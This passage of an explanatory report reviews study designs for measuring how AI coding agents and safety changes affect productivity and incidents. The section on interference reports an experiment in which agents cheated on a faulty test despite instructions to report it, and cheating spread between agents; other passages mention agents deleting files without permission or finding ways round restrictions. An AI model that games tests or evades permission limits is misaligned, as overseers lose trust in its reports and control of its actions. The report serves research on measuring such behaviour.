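| Warnings from code-checking software | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

An asterisk marks an estimate that chance alone could easily explain. Cursor's benefit faded quickly, which the averages don't show. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no clear gain after that, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

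A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not that the whole project kept using it. Projects without the file may have used Cursor or another AI tool privately. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly raised two months before the agent arrived, so the 43% may partly reflect an increase that had already begun. They call such early differences concerning, but not widespread enough to show a clear violation of parallel trends.

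*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed this data. Among projects for which an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% where nobody had committed instructions for AI tools and by 27% where somebody had. The instructions may not account for all of this gap, because the projects chose whether to write them. The researchers acknowledge that better engineering discipline or more capable models may explain part of it.

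The study that comes closest to examining a changed default is by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that didn't. Weekly code merges rose by 39% after the agent became Cursor's default mode. LeadDev reports no significant rise in reverts, which undo merged changes. With only eight comparison organisations, one unusual organisation could noticeably shift the estimate.

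*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's internal rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. The researchers used the output of engineers who had neither tool to predict what early adopters would have done without one. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, the estimated effect was about −1%, close to the zero expected before the rollout. The adopters were still self-selected, and all three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

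### Comparing an agent or team with itself

Self-controlled designs compare the same person, team or agent at different times, without a separate comparison group. This removes confounding from stable traits such as skill, but not from anything that changes from week to week.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot heavily than in weeks when they didn't use it, after adjustment for the time they spent coding and browsing. Attributing the difference to Copilot assumes that, after these adjustments, nothing else affects both Copilot use and output in the same week, but an easy batch of tasks could affect both.

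Heilman and colleagues tested two other explanations. Use of Microsoft's AI tools in programs such as Word and Excel had almost no association with pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI probably doesn't explain the result. An engineer's Copilot use also predicted a difference of only 1–2% in teammates' pull requests, which counts against a shared deadline as the cause. Neither check rules out an easy batch of tasks as the cause.

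For incidents, a better model may be the self-controlled case series, which researchers developed to study harm after vaccination. *Core Concepts* explains that the method compares how often an event happens to people in a window after an exposure with how often it happens to the same people at other times.

Suppose researchers follow deployments for a year, during which each gets one model upgrade, and record 60 incidents. Twelve fall in the four weeks after an upgrade and 48 in the other 48 weeks. The rate is 3 incidents per week after an upgrade and 1 per week otherwise, so the rate ratio is 3. If agents did twice as many runs per week in the four weeks after an upgrade as in the other weeks, the ratio per run is 1.5. Deployments without incidents don't affect the ratio, so researchers can concentrate on those that had at least one.

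*Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* lists three assumptions of this design, and agents could easily violate all of them:

1. One event must not make another more likely. Problems with coding agents cluster, as Tang and colleagues found, but when events are rare, researchers can count only the first.
2. An event must not affect later exposure. A company may delay an upgrade after an incident, or introduce approval because of one.
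3. An event must not end the observation. A company may shut the agent down.

Researchers can check the second assumption by plotting incidents in the weeks before the change. In *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing*, hospital admissions dipped in the 28 days before vaccination, apparently because ill people postponed it, so the study treated those days separately. For an approval rule, the plot would probably show a peak instead, because the incidents that prompted the rule would fall just before it. Those incidents would raise the "before" rate and make approval look more effective than it is. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* warns that leaving out the days before exposure may overcorrect.

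The design also works best for temporary exposures, such as a permission that a company grants for one weekend and then withdraws. A permanent upgrade is harder to study because all the data with the upgrade come later than the data without it, so its effect could be confused with other changes over time.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Randomised field experiments have selection problems too. In early 2025 METR had experienced open-source developers do randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it, and found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. It began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the second experiment's results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

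Some developers declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 tasks and doesn't change the time for another 50 of the same length, so it saves 25% overall. If developers withhold 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will measure a saving of about 14%.

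METR's raw estimates were that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI and new developers 4% less. The ranges around both estimates included no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. It plans to try shorter experiments with better compliance, as well as observational data.

An experiment on approval could fail in a similar way if users avoided it by doing their riskiest jobs in another tool.

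### What would have to change to study incidents

These studies measured productivity and code quality, not misbehaviour. A security warning from code-checking software doesn't show that an agent exceeded its permissions. The same designs would work for studying unauthorised actions, but researchers would need company logs, because a public repository doesn't record what an agent was allowed to do.

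These studies would also need many runs. In a difference-in-differences study with 100 incidents per group in each period, before and after the change, chance alone could produce anything from a 32% fall to a 48% rise, even if incidents were independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 20%, the study would need about 630 incidents per group in each period. At the imagined rate of 10 incidents per 100,000 runs, that is 6.3 million runs per group in each period, and clustering would raise the number further.

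If the change is a model upgrade, they would also have to measure the detector's sensitivity again for the new model.

### Several changes at once

Natural experiments with agents are harder to interpret than most in medicine because the products change so often. A provider may release a new model, a new default and a new monitor in the same week, and a before-and-after study can then estimate only their combined effect. Researchers may be able to separate the new model's effect from the rest if some companies kept the old model but received the other changes. They should record the exact versions and dates, and ask each company what else it changed.

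Researchers can sometimes end a study before the next change. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended theirs on April 29, 2026, shortly before Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would lose Claude Code. In later data, engineers who had been told to switch would have looked like willing adopters of Copilot CLI.

The comparison group may change too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers. Because apparent non-users might have been using AI privately, the researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. This largely avoids hidden AI use, but other differences between the two years can bias the estimate. They checked for this bias with placebo tests on ordinary coding tools.

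Users also adapt. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) summarises a study by Cursor and Sarkar of developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. After better models arrived, developers at first did more work of similar difficulty, and took on more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple messages rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%. Cursor has a commercial interest in this result, but the pattern is plausible.

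This adaptation could hide an improvement in safety. Suppose a new model halves the incident rate in high-stakes work from 20 to 10 per 10,000 runs, and in low-stakes work from 1 to 0.5. If users respond by raising the share of high-stakes runs from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 2.9 to 3.35. With the old mix, it would have fallen to 1.45. A company needs both the actual rate and the rate under the old mix, because the model is safer at each kind of work even though the company is having more incidents per run.

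### When one agent's treatment affects another

All these designs normally assume that a change to one agent doesn't affect the agents in the comparison group. Violations of this assumption, which statisticians call interference, are likely whenever agents share code, messages or memory.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round.

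On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove contagion, because neighbours may have copied the same third agent. But Vaid also ran experiments that controlled what each agent saw. In these, adding one accepted cheat to a team's record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

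The spread depended heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, which all used GPT-5.6-luna, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The study is strong evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but it can't show how often this happens in companies.

Interference can make a safeguard look weaker than it is. Suppose 30% of the agents sharing a repository would cheat without a safeguard, and the company gives one to half of them. Cheating falls to 10% among those agents, and to 20% among the others because they see fewer cheats to copy. Comparing the two halves shows a difference of 10 percentage points, although the safeguard reduced cheating by 20 points among the agents that had it.

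Researchers can avoid this by comparing whole groups that have no contact with each other. Vaid compared networks this way and found that warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% in networks without warnings. Comparing whole groups makes the sample much smaller, however. The network experiment included 9,167 agents but only 12 networks, and Vaid acknowledges that it had little power to detect whether the pattern of connections mattered.

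Changes also spread from person to person. At Microsoft, engineers had more than three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI when over a quarter of the colleagues who shared their manager's manager already used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether this was influence or similar people working together, so a team waiting for its turn in a staggered rollout may already be copying the habits of a neighboring team.

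### How long does a finding last?

A careful study can be out of date by the time it is published. In November 2025, He et al. published a study of projects that had adopted Cursor by March of that year. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), which studies Java projects, needs a 13-month window for each project, and the agent may run on a very different model at the end of that window than at the start.

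Productivity results have changed within a couple of years. Cursor's benefit faded after two months, but the gain at Microsoft in 2026 lasted all four months of the study. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the newer tools are better, and that an average across projects falls as less enthusiastic users join. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, while the cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with autonomous agents. Their estimates also tracked major model launches.

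Safety findings about what an agent can access will probably last longer than findings about how a model behaves. An estimate of how often one model deletes files without permission describes that model in the deployments studied, and may not hold after an upgrade. But if an agent has no permission to delete backups and no way to obtain it, a new model can't delete them either, though it may be better at finding a way round the restriction.

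Researchers can keep a study useful for longer by reporting results separately for each model and keeping the detector and case definition ready for the next model. They can also ask a few companies to run the old and new models side by side for several weeks, assigning tasks between them at random. Researchers could then check whether the old estimate still applies before the companies switch off the old model.
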